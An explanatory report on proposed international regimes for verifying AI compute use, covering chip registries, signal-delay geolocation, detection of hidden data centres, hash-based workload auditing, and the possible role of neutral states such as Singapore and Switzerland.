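# International verification of AI compute and the role of neutral states such as Singapore and Switzerland

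## What would a compute verification regime check?

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, together with the chips and data centres that supply it. Since about 2023, researchers have drafted international agreements that would limit how much compute anyone may use to build more capable AI. Each state in such an agreement would want to know that the others are complying. A compute verification regime is a proposed set of rules, measuring equipment and inspectors that would let states check one another's use of AI chips, the processors specialised for AI work. No such regime exists as of December 2026.

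*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as any process by which the members of an agreement can assess each other's compliance. In terms taken from computer security, the party that must show it is keeping the rules is the prover, and the party that checks its claims is the verifier, which may be another state or an international body. In a treaty between the United States and China, each would be both. Checking normally starts from a declaration, the prover's formal statement of its chips, sites and workloads (jobs that run on AI chips). The verifier then looks for errors and omissions in the declaration.

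### Why states may refuse a deal they cannot check

A state that restrains itself gives something up, and it may gain nothing if it acts alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a careless AI project that puts weapons of mass destruction within the reach of terrorists. If a state secures its own projects but a rival does not, it still faces those terrorists and has weakened its own industry. Harack and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would prefer mutual restraint to a race but neither wants to be the only one holding back. Restraint can last if the two deal with each other repeatedly and each can quickly detect the other's cheating, because a state that cheats then expects a response. Verification only helps states detect cheating, and they still have to respond to it themselves.

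States did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had worked out how to verify it, which took decades. The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. So states do sign agreements they cannot check if they think a cheat would gain little. With AI the gain could be large, and Harack and colleagues think states may demand a high degree of certainty before they sign.

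### Why compute

The technical ingredients of an AI system are data, algorithms and compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case for governing AI through compute. Compute is detectable, because a large training run needs thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up how fast they calculate. And very few firms can make the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The Dutch company ASML is the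 only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chip designs.

Data and algorithms are poorer targets for verification than compute. Once someone has published an algorithm, anyone can easily copy it, so taking down the original does not stop it from spreading. The US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Finished models are also hard to control. Thieves can copy a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and a single copy runs on so few chips that an inspector would struggle to find it. Most proposals therefore focus on training, which uses many more chips.

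In 2025 the argument reached the United Nations, in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a six-page brief whose authors are independent scientists and do not state a UN position. The board repeats the properties above and adds that compute is necessary: the amount that goes into training frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. It also gives a reason for not inspecting the models themselves. Nobody can yet read a model's inner workings well enough to prove anything about them to another party. In the board's view a verifier could establish, now or soon:

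- how much compute a developer has, and how it divides between training and inference (running a trained model);
- where the compute stands, at least roughly;
- where the training data came from;
- whether the developer carried out the safety tests it had promised.

The board also describes a reporting scheme, which it considers technically feasible. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the chips would confirm the notification before granting access. The board found that experts disagreed widely about checks that work through the hardware. Optimists said these would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists considered them completely impossible.

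Compute remains a proxy for the dangers that worry states. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that the rules would ideally ban dangerous AI, but nobody understands the dangers well enough to do that, so it settles for checking that chips are not doing large training runs. Sastry and colleagues concede that a specialised model built with little compute could also pose major risks. Harack and colleagues note that the best consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as AI chips. Excluding gaming computers from the regime would therefore leave a gap, but including them would be very intrusive.

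### Which rules could be checked

The most familiar proposal is to cap the size of a training run, measured by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban any run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Other drafts that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the ban at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷, so the proposed caps differ by up to a factor of a thousand. A cap of 10²⁴ would ban runs as large as some that have already taken place, such as the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

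A cap is one of several possibilities:

| Rule | Example | What the verifier must find out |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training size | No run above 10²⁴ FLOP | The total arithmetic in each run, including runs that a developer splits between sites |
| Inference only | A data centre answers users' requests and trains nothing | Whether a workload is inference or training |
| Approved models only | A model goes into mass use only after passing tests for help with weapons of mass destruction | Which model the chips are running, and whether it is the one that passed |
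| Agreed training code and data | No training on certain biological sequence data | What code and data the run really used |
| Pause | No new large training runs; chips that nobody can monitor stay switched off | That no forbidden run is under way anywhere |

The examples for approved models and for training data follow Baker and colleagues, who argue that checking any rule involves much of the same work, namely finding out which models, code and data the chips handled and then running the agreed tests on them. These checks can show that a rule was followed without showing that it achieved its purpose. For example, a verifier can establish that a training run stayed under its limit without learning whether the resulting model is safe.

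The rules differ in how much companies would have to reveal. Inspectors could check a compute cap with little more than totals, but a rule on training data would require some access to material that companies guard as their most valuable property. Engineers have therefore proposed network taps, which copy the traffic on data centre cables, and cryptographic commitments, which are short strings that commit a company to a piece of data without revealing it.

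Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that AI would keep improving even under a cap set below the size of today's runs, because better data and algorithms get more out of the same compute. A cap would therefore not amount to a pause, which would be cruder to enforce. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, thinks in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would allow the data centres to be turned back on.

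A more recent proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), would limit the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable, without limiting any single run. In the paper's example, that share falls from 66% to 20%. Companies would log every workload and the chip-hours it used. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not withstand the pressure to cheat that a slowdown would create, but argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

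### A worked example

Suppose a training run uses 10²⁶ FLOP and each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, excluding time spent waiting for data.

- 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 2.9 million chip-days
- 2.9 million chip-days ÷ 100 days ≈ 29,000 chips

Koopmanschap and Barten use an estimate of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. The run would need a big industrial site, but it would occupy only about one in 700 of those chips for a little over three months.

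If algorithms improve tenfold, 10²⁵ FLOP can achieve what previously took 10²⁶. The same result then takes 290,000 chip-days, or 2,900 chips running for 100 days. Another tenfold improvement reduces that to 290 chips. If the cap stays at 10²⁶, a state can obey it and still build a much stronger system than the negotiators had in mind. If they lower the cap to keep up with the algorithms, inspectors have to look for ever smaller groups of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail first. Baker and colleagues accept that no regime could suppress a given capability indefinitely, and see verification as a way to oversee the newest systems while states prepare defences.

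The same arithmetic can test draft rules. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip; 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) At the rate assumed above, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP, so the limit protects the ban well. But they would need only 18 days to reach 10²², the level at which a run requires approval, so the limit does little to protect the approval rule.

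### Three jobs

Whatever the rule, verification involves three jobs. The verifier has to know about all the chips, both existing ones and those that factories add each year. Chips that nobody has declared or brought under monitoring are called hidden capacity. The verifier also has to establish that the declared chips are used only as the parties agreed. Finally, somebody has to judge whether any discrepancy is a violation.

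A state that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest part of the checking, so strong checks in one area don't make up for neglect in another. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that they focus more on monitoring declared chips than on controlling new ones or finding hidden ones. Baker and colleagues separate verification from enforcement, following the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies nuclear compliance and leaves penalties to states.

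According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), international proposals are still at the conceptual or early negotiation stage and depend on technical mechanisms that nobody has yet built to the necessary standard. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for the treaty they propose does not exist.

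Some national and commercial arrangements resemble parts of a verification regime, but the two described here give foreign governments no right to inspect. Nvidia's tool for confirming where its chips are covers more than 100,000 data centre processors, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, but its purpose is to support US export controls. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported in December 2026 that leading AI companies had agreed under a US accord to hire external auditors by the end of the year.

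### Neutral states and middle powers

Rivals may not want each other's inspectors in their data centres, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that a third party everyone trusts can be hard to find. Neutral states are the obvious candidates, though people use "neutral" loosely.

Switzerland's permanent neutrality is a legal status that the European powers recognised in 1815. It obliges the country to stay out of other states' wars, but not to treat both sides alike in trade or technology. Singapore's non-alignment is a policy, which its government can depart from without breaking any treaty. In November 2026 Singapore, the United States and eight other countries signed a US-led declaration on securing AI supply chains, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). China did not sign. The declaration is not a military alliance, but a Chinese negotiator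 would have reason to ask about it.

A middle power is a state with influence on AI or diplomacy but without the weight of the United States or China, and it may be firmly aligned with one of them. *AI needs trust*, a September 2026 article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, proposes Australia as a provider of verification. Australia is a treaty ally of the United States and signed the same declaration as Singapore. However good Australia's inspectors were, China would be opening its data centres to a US ally.

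## How could inspectors find and count the chips?

Inspectors need to know how many AI chips exist and where they are before they can check what the chips are doing. They could search for data centres or follow the chips from the factories that make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends concentrating on the chips. Chip factories are few and hard to hide, whereas developers are getting better at splitting one training run across many data centres, so a state could spread a forbidden run over sites that each look harmless.

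### From the factory to the scrapheap

Most AI chips begin as silicon wafers at TSMC. A packaging plant then joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory from one of the three memory makers. TSMC dominates this advanced packaging too, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative that matches its scale or yield. Inspectors at these plants could keep separate counts of the processors made, the memory delivered and the finished chips shipped. The counts should agree once inspectors allow for defective parts, so anyone diverting chips at this stage would have to falsify several companies' records.

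Those books cover less and less of China's supply. By early 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI. A regime that included China would need inspectors in the factories that supply Huawei.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the routes that Nvidia's chips take after they leave the factory. Nvidia sells some directly to customers, some through server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and the rest through a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. Each sale produces invoices, shipping documents and warehouse records, which an auditor can use to trace a random sample of chips. But companies can forge documents, and Avellar and Grunewald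 rate this method's effectiveness as low. If chips are resold abroad, the auditor also needs access to a foreign company's records.

Once the chips are in a data centre, inspectors can read the serial numbers on a random sample and compare them with the records. Suppose a site declares 100,000 chips but has secretly removed 1,000 of them, or 1%. Each chip the inspectors ask to see has a 99% chance of being there. If they ask to see 300, the chance that all of them are there is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the check would expose the removal about 95% of the time.

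That assumes the inspectors can recognise a real chip. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that they put non-working replicas, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers that had already gone to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test that the equipment works and check the labels for tampering. A slower but stronger check is to switch a chip on and verify its identity using its built-in cryptographic key.

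They also suggest that officials pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips in. The short deadline is a good way to show that the chips have not left the country. It would be less useful for a treaty, because a state hiding chips on its own territory could return one from a secret site as easily as from a declared one.

Broken chips need records as well. At a US supercomputing centre with 1,056 Nvidia chips, staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a country with a million chips would have about 4,500 failures a year. If it could write off chips without handing them over, it could report working chips as broken and build up a hidden stock.

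### The registry and the opening declaration

A registry would list every chip with its serial number, owner and site, and owners would have to report each sale, move or failure. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include one. The difficult moment is the start, when a state declares the chips it already has and nobody has been keeping track. Inspectors would have to check the declaration against a balance:

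chips made or imported − chips exported − chips destroyed = chips the state should have

Suppose factory and customs records show that a country has acquired 1,000,000 chips, exported 40,000 and scrapped 10,000. It should have 950,000, so if it declares 930,000, it has 20,000 to explain. Part of the gap may be due to ordinary delays. Chip vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which Epoch AI notes can be a company that assembles servers. The chips may not be running in a data centre until months later.

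Epoch AI has estimated the world's stock of AI chips without any right to inspect them. Koopmanschap and Barten take their world total of 20.2 million chips from these estimates. The unit appears to be the H100-equivalent, a measure of computing power, because Epoch AI puts Google's 5 million H100-equivalents at about 25% of the world total. One of Google's newest chips counts as roughly 2.3 H100s, so a registry would have to count the physical chips of each model and then convert the counts to H100-equivalents.

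Epoch could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to a named company. Five US companies own over 70% of the total, so most of the counting would involve few owners. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch assigned 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixed group of smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, research laboratories and unknown owners. Less is known about where the chips are. The facilities in Epoch's catalogue of large data centres house only 15% of the total.

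Inspectors with access to customer records should do much better than researchers working from public documents. In Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the United States and China audit the chip supply together. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% of 20.2 million H100-equivalents would be about 300,000, enough for thirty sites of 10,000 each.

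Sales records can be far from the truth because they list smuggled chips under their first buyer. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China through 2025 in breach of US export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Comparing two countries' trade statistics is one way to find smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Avellar and Grunewald would start their return requests in Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore, where they see a high risk of diversion.

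### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can also give evidence of its own position. Recent AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key. A landmark, meaning a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it, and the landmark times the round trip. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time limits the distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

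Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If the signed reply reaches the landmark within 2 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 600 km there and back, so the chip is at most 300 km away. Signals in optical fibre move at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 200 km. Cables also take detours, and the chip needs time to sign. As *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains, such delays only make the circle around the landmark larger than necessary. With several landmarks, the chip must be where the circles overlap.

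Other methods try to locate a chip more exactly. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes one that compares the measurements with past delays and picks the most likely location, which gives up the physical guarantee that the light-speed limit provides. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could use fast private fibre to make a chip seem to be somewhere else. This could fool a verifier who assumes ordinary internet speeds, but not one who assumes only that signals can't travel faster than light. An owner can also delay the replies, but then the chip only fails to prove that it is nearby.

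The greater weakness is that anyone who extracts the chip's key can put another machine near the landmark to answer for the chip, while the real chip is used elsewhere. A hacked landmark could also report false times.

The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Engineers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that the chip do the timing itself and report only that it is inside a permitted area, which would suit a government that does not want to publish the positions of its data centres.

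A signed reply that places a chip within 200 km of Singapore does not show which country the chip is in, because that circle includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia. Telling neighbouring countries apart requires much shorter delays and landmarks close to the data centre. A chip in a warehouse or shipping container cannot reply. Neither can a chip at a secret site with no outside connection, and inspectors would notice the missing reply only if the registry already listed that chip.

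Above all, inspectors cannot tell from a chip's location who is using it. Cloud companies rent out computing power over the internet, so a chip in Malaysia could pass every test while training a model for a developer in Shanghai. Epoch's ownership figures have the same gap, since they assign rented chips to the cloud company and leave out whatever Chinese companies rent abroad. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer. They rate this as moderately effective, and no export control authority does it yet.

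### Which part fails first?

Koopmanschap and Barten have made the most systematic attempt to find the weak point in verification. They start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to be used to break the agreement must be under control. This requires keeping monitored chips from being used for anything forbidden ("preventing escape"), bringing every new chip into a monitored facility ("preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition") and finding the chips already outside the regime ("detecting hidden capacity").

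Under these headings, the eight proposals contain 34 kinds of measure, of which 15 deal with escape, 11 with acquisition and 8 with detection. Seven of the proposals include inspections inside data centres, but only three include inspections of chip factories and two include searches for illegal trade in chips. Six include the use of satellites. Two have no measure for finding hidden sites.

For each of the three sub-problems, Koopmanschap and Barten ask whether there is a size of violation below which the measures stop working. They expect control over declared chips to survive a falling threshold, because inspectors monitor the chips individually and can cut a facility's power as a last resort. Control over new chips should last too, because a secret factory for advanced chips is infeasible today and governments could, in the worst case, halt production at the few plants that exist. They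 expect control over hidden capacity to fail first, because smaller sites leave weaker traces and are harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings.

The ranking is convincing, but the reassurance about the other two parts is less so. Koopmanschap and Barten assume a set of controls for each and treat it as technically sufficient. They leave out consumer graphics cards and legal and commercial obstacles, and they do not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Control over declared chips might therefore fail for reasons unrelated to the threshold.

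### Looking for hidden sites

From the outside, a data centre is recognisable mainly by its cooling equipment. In the table below, the sizes, power figures and descriptions follow Koopmanschap and Barten. The times are calculated assuming 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second per chip, as in the earlier example.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer sees | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
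|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers on a fairly small building | 3 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on many hospitals and hotels | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 290 days | 79 years |

Inspectors can reliably use satellite images to find data centres above about 10 MW, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size fits into about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have cooling towers, so a tower is a clue that the building is a data centre. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Below 10 MW, this clue disappears. The evidence for this limit is thin, since it comes from one researcher's image classifier, which found every data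 centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may well do better with non-public images.

Whether the satellites' detection limit matters depends on the treaty's compute cap. A site too small for satellites to recognise would need years to exceed a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, but a site of 1,000 chips could within a month exceed the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose. The strictest treaties would therefore depend most on methods for finding small sites, which are the least reliable.

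Electricity records offer a second way to search. AI chips draw a steady load day and night, unlike an office, but so do smelters, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines. US officials have counted 137 cryptocurrency mines in their own country. By one estimate, there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Inspectors could visit every site above 10 MW. They would also need electricity companies to share their records, which would not show power that a state generates on site.

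A data center's heat is hard to eliminate, though a state can disperse it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines an extreme case, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. The cluster would give off 150 to 200 MW of heat, but in most open coastal water it would warm the surface by less than the natural variation in temperature. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of its electrical transformers from 5 to 20 km away. They would usually have to be inside the state's territorial waters, where ships and wind farms make similar sounds.

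A cluster hidden at sea would be easier to spot during construction than once it was finished. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables that such a cluster needs, and satellites can follow them. The cluster would also be hard to repair. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 chips, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and many common faults need someone to unplug and clean a part by hand. Teague and colleagues therefore think a cheat would more likely choose an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building.

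Other technical methods have narrower uses. Intercepting traffic outside a data centre may reveal nothing, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays on the internal network, and a state can disconnect the site from outside networks altogether. Sensors that pick up vibration from pumps and fans have to be close to an underground site, so they can help only to confirm an existing suspicion about it.

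Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification, each of which could reveal hidden sites as well as cheating at declared ones. States could start the first two without inventing anything new. Both work less well when few people know the secret, as at a small site, or when those people are loyal or lie well. An international body may also struggle to use national intelligence, because a government that says it knows of a secret data centre may be unwilling to show how it knows, and outsiders cannot easily check the claim.

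Combining methods helps, since a building that looks normal may still be exposed by its power use or by an employee. Koopmanschap and Barten still do not rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Their rough upper limit for such a site is about a million, the amount they think would remain unaccounted for after a thorough tracing of owners. Hidden chips may also be spread across many places. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* describes how a cheat could collect thousands of chips in small groups, each too small to require reporting. If inspectors found one group, the owner could deny any wrongdoing. Checks at declared sites would do little to find these chips, just as they failed to reveal Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme.

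### Do old chips matter less each year?

But hidden chips would matter less over time if every new chip went into the registry, because the hidden stock could not grow and the monitored stock would. Koopmanschap and Barten themselves say that, with full control of new chips, inspectors would need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins.

Production figures partly support the argument that hidden chips matter less as the world's stock grows. Epoch AI estimates that shipments of Google's TPU chips through one supplier, Broadcom, reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice the figure for the previous quarter and a tenth of the world total of 20.2 million. If a state hid a million H100-equivalents when the world had 20 million, it would hold 5% of the total. If the monitored stock then doubled every year, the hidden share would fall to about 0.6% in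 three years, and a secret project would have little chance of overtaking the open ones.

But at the rate used in the table, a million hidden chips could still complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three days, and they could do so again three years later. With better algorithms they could do more. A contributor to the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* points out that algorithms spread to secret projects while chips do not. For this reason Plan A keeps adding monitored chips and severely limits algorithmic progress. The reply is therefore good if the aim is to stop a cheat from getting ahead, but weak if the aim is to stop anyone anywhere from building a certain kind of system. It also fails if the treaty stops chip production, because the monitored stock then stops growing and the hidden share stops shrinking.

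Inspectors could not count on hidden chips wearing out within the first years of a treaty. At a failure rate of 0.45% a year, more than 95% of the chips would still be working after ten years. Old chips probably fail more often than that, and a secret site would struggle to get spare parts, so the stock could shrink faster.

The reply also assumes that the registry misses almost nothing. Epoch's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled, about 3% of the world total. If the registry kept missing 3% of new chips, the hidden share would never fall. Missing even 1% of Broadcom's shipments in that one quarter would leave 20,000 H100-equivalents uncounted, enough for two sites of the smallest size that satellites can recognise.

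Inspectors' ability to find and count chips depends heavily on how good the records are for chips sold before any treaty exists. Avellar and Grunewald think most of their methods could be running within about a year under US export law, using auditors and existing technology. If chips were registered now, inspectors would not have to track them down later.

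## How could computations be checked without revealing them?

After inspectors have found a data centre and counted its chips, they still have to find out what the chips are doing. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn "essentially nothing" about its computations without special tools.

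Giving inspectors full access to the servers would solve that problem but create a worse one, because they could also copy the model's weights, the developer's training methods and users' private conversations. A government that fears losing an AI race would be very unlikely to let its rival's officials do that. The verifier therefore needs a way to learn whether a particular claim is true, such as "these chips ran only inference last month", without learning anything else.

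### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues divide verification at known data centres into two tasks. The verifier has to check that the declared workloads are what the prover says they are and follow the rules, and that the chips did nothing else. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle accomplish both tasks.

| Layer | How it works | What it rests on |
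|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip logs traces of its activity for confidential analysis | An honest chip maker, and secret keys that stay secret |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips exchange, and analysts compare it with the declaration | Taps that nobody has tampered with or found a way around |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use or similar signals, and trusted computers check whether the declared work accounts for all of it | Accurate meters, and good estimates of how much power a workload should draw |
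| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Enough people knowing the secret, and one of them talking |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Staff being unable to lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Findings that other countries may be unable to check |

Baker and colleagues expect that a state could probably get around the first three layers until engineers have made substantial progress on them. Their analysis is a working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews and has not been formally peer reviewed.

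They call the layers "largely independent", which slightly overstates the independence of taps and sensors. Both need secure computers to analyse their data and guards to prevent tampering with the equipment. A state that corrupted the guards could defeat both layers at once.

### Inside the chip or around it

Some AI chips, including Nvidia's H100 and newer Blackwell chips, already support confidential computing, which keeps data hidden while the chip processes it and produces a signed statement of which code ran. An outsider can use these statements to confirm that a server has loaded the expected model and that nobody has altered the code, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers. The Oxford group considers confidential computing usable today, at a limited scale, for computations that are not very sensitive.

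This technology would be much harder to rely on in a treaty between rivals, because the verifier has to trust the company that designed the chip, the factory that made it and whoever manages the keys. Chinese inspectors would have to trust Nvidia when checking American data centres, and American inspectors would have to trust Huawei when checking Chinese ones. The prover also keeps the chip in its own building and can take it apart, and current versions offer limited protection against skilled physical attacks. They are also impractical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

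In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), Cankaya advises against trying to design a new chip that both sides would trust. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, and the change is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control specialists have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. A new AI chip would also take years to reach data centres.

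Devices around the chip avoid some of these problems. Engineers could fit them to existing servers and make them simple enough to inspect. Cankaya wants them in place within weeks or months, at less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. Nobody has shown that a complete system can meet these goals. Baker and colleagues add that the strongest network taps would need new hardware next to the chips, so stricter verification would take longer to deploy.

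Specialists increasingly favour such devices. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people mostly agreed on a basic design. The prover declares its workloads, and the verifier checks them with added devices and a small, isolated group of computers.

### From a user's request to a verdict

The idea of recording AI work for later inspection goes back at least to 2023, when Yonadav Shavit proposed that developers keep a transcript of their training so that rules on large training runs could be verified. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a more general system that could record both training and inference. His paper is a working draft, and he asks specialists to point out its mistakes.

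The system depends on hashes. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string, called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a different one. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. If a company hands over a hash today and the data next year, the verifier can check whether the company has altered the data since. A hash used in this way is called a cryptographic commitment.

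Suppose a user sends a question to a chatbot. The first five steps record what happens:

1. The question reaches the servers through a cable, and the answer leaves by the same cable. A network tap copies all the traffic, including other users' questions and file transfers, without distinguishing between them.
2. The tap turns each batch of traffic into a hash and sends out only the hashes. It does not add the time, because a dishonest tap could hide stolen information in the last digits. The prover and the verifier each note when a hash arrives.
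3. A splitter in the optical fibre gives both sides the same hashes, and both store them.
4. The prover calculates the hashes again from its own copy of the traffic. If they match, it knows that the tap has sent nothing but the agreed hashes.
5. The prover keeps the original traffic, or whatever it needs to reproduce it, and writes a manifest stating what each stretch of traffic contained.

The verifier can check the record at any later time, for as long as the prover keeps the data:

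6. The verifier picks some hashes at random. It sends its choice through a one-way link to a group of isolated computers at the prover's site.
7. The prover feeds in the original traffic behind those hashes, along with the technical details needed to repeat the computation.
8. At least three sets of computers check that the traffic matches the hashes, and then run the model again on the user's question. The prover trusts one set, the verifier another and a third party the last.
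9. If the answer comes out the same, software checks whether the workload followed the rules. It might check that this was inference and not training, that the model was an approved one, or that the answer didn't help with a forbidden use.
10. The three sets compare their verdicts. If they agree, a result leaves the room in a form that both sides settled beforehand. If nothing is wrong, this can be as little as the list of hashes checked.

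A prover that cannot produce data matching a hash fails the check outright. If the repeated computation gives a different answer, the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault, and someone has to investigate. If the three verdicts differ, nothing leaves the room, and someone has to investigate the disagreement too. Cankaya leaves the investigation to others because it is partly political.

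The prover's data never leaves its premises, even in encrypted form. The alternative is to send the data to a few shared facilities, perhaps on neutral territory. These would be easier to guard than a facility at every data centre, but the prover would have to let its data off site.

Separating the recording from the checking makes cheating harder. The tap can stay very simple because the complicated software runs elsewhere. The verifier can also recheck the stored records a year later with better software, so a cheat has to get past programs that did not exist when the records were made.

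### Whom each side has to trust

Cankaya's aim is that neither side should have to trust a chip supplied by the other.

| Part of the system | What could go wrong | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Network tap | It sends the prover's secrets to the verifier | The prover recalculates every hash |
| Prover's stored data | The prover changes it after the event | The verifier already holds the hashes |
| Equipment that forwards results to the verifier | It belongs to the prover, which could alter a result | The verifier's device receives a copy of what went out and compares it |
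| Checking computers | One side's computer gives a false verdict or leaks data | No result leaves unless all the computers agree |
| Fibre splitters and one-way links | Someone has modified them | Both sides inspect them; the simplest splitter is two strands of glass fused together |
| Guards, cameras and seals | Someone bribes a guard or swaps a device | Mixed teams watch each other, and inspectors examine parts at random |

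The prover has its own equipment forward the results because a dishonest device could hide signals in the light or in the timing of its messages. Converting the light to electricity and back removes anything hidden in the light. To disguise the timing, the equipment can send the results in batches or at random moments. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a related design in which mutually untrusted processors check the same hashes. It deals only with showing that no undeclared workload ran, so someone else would have to judge the declared workloads.

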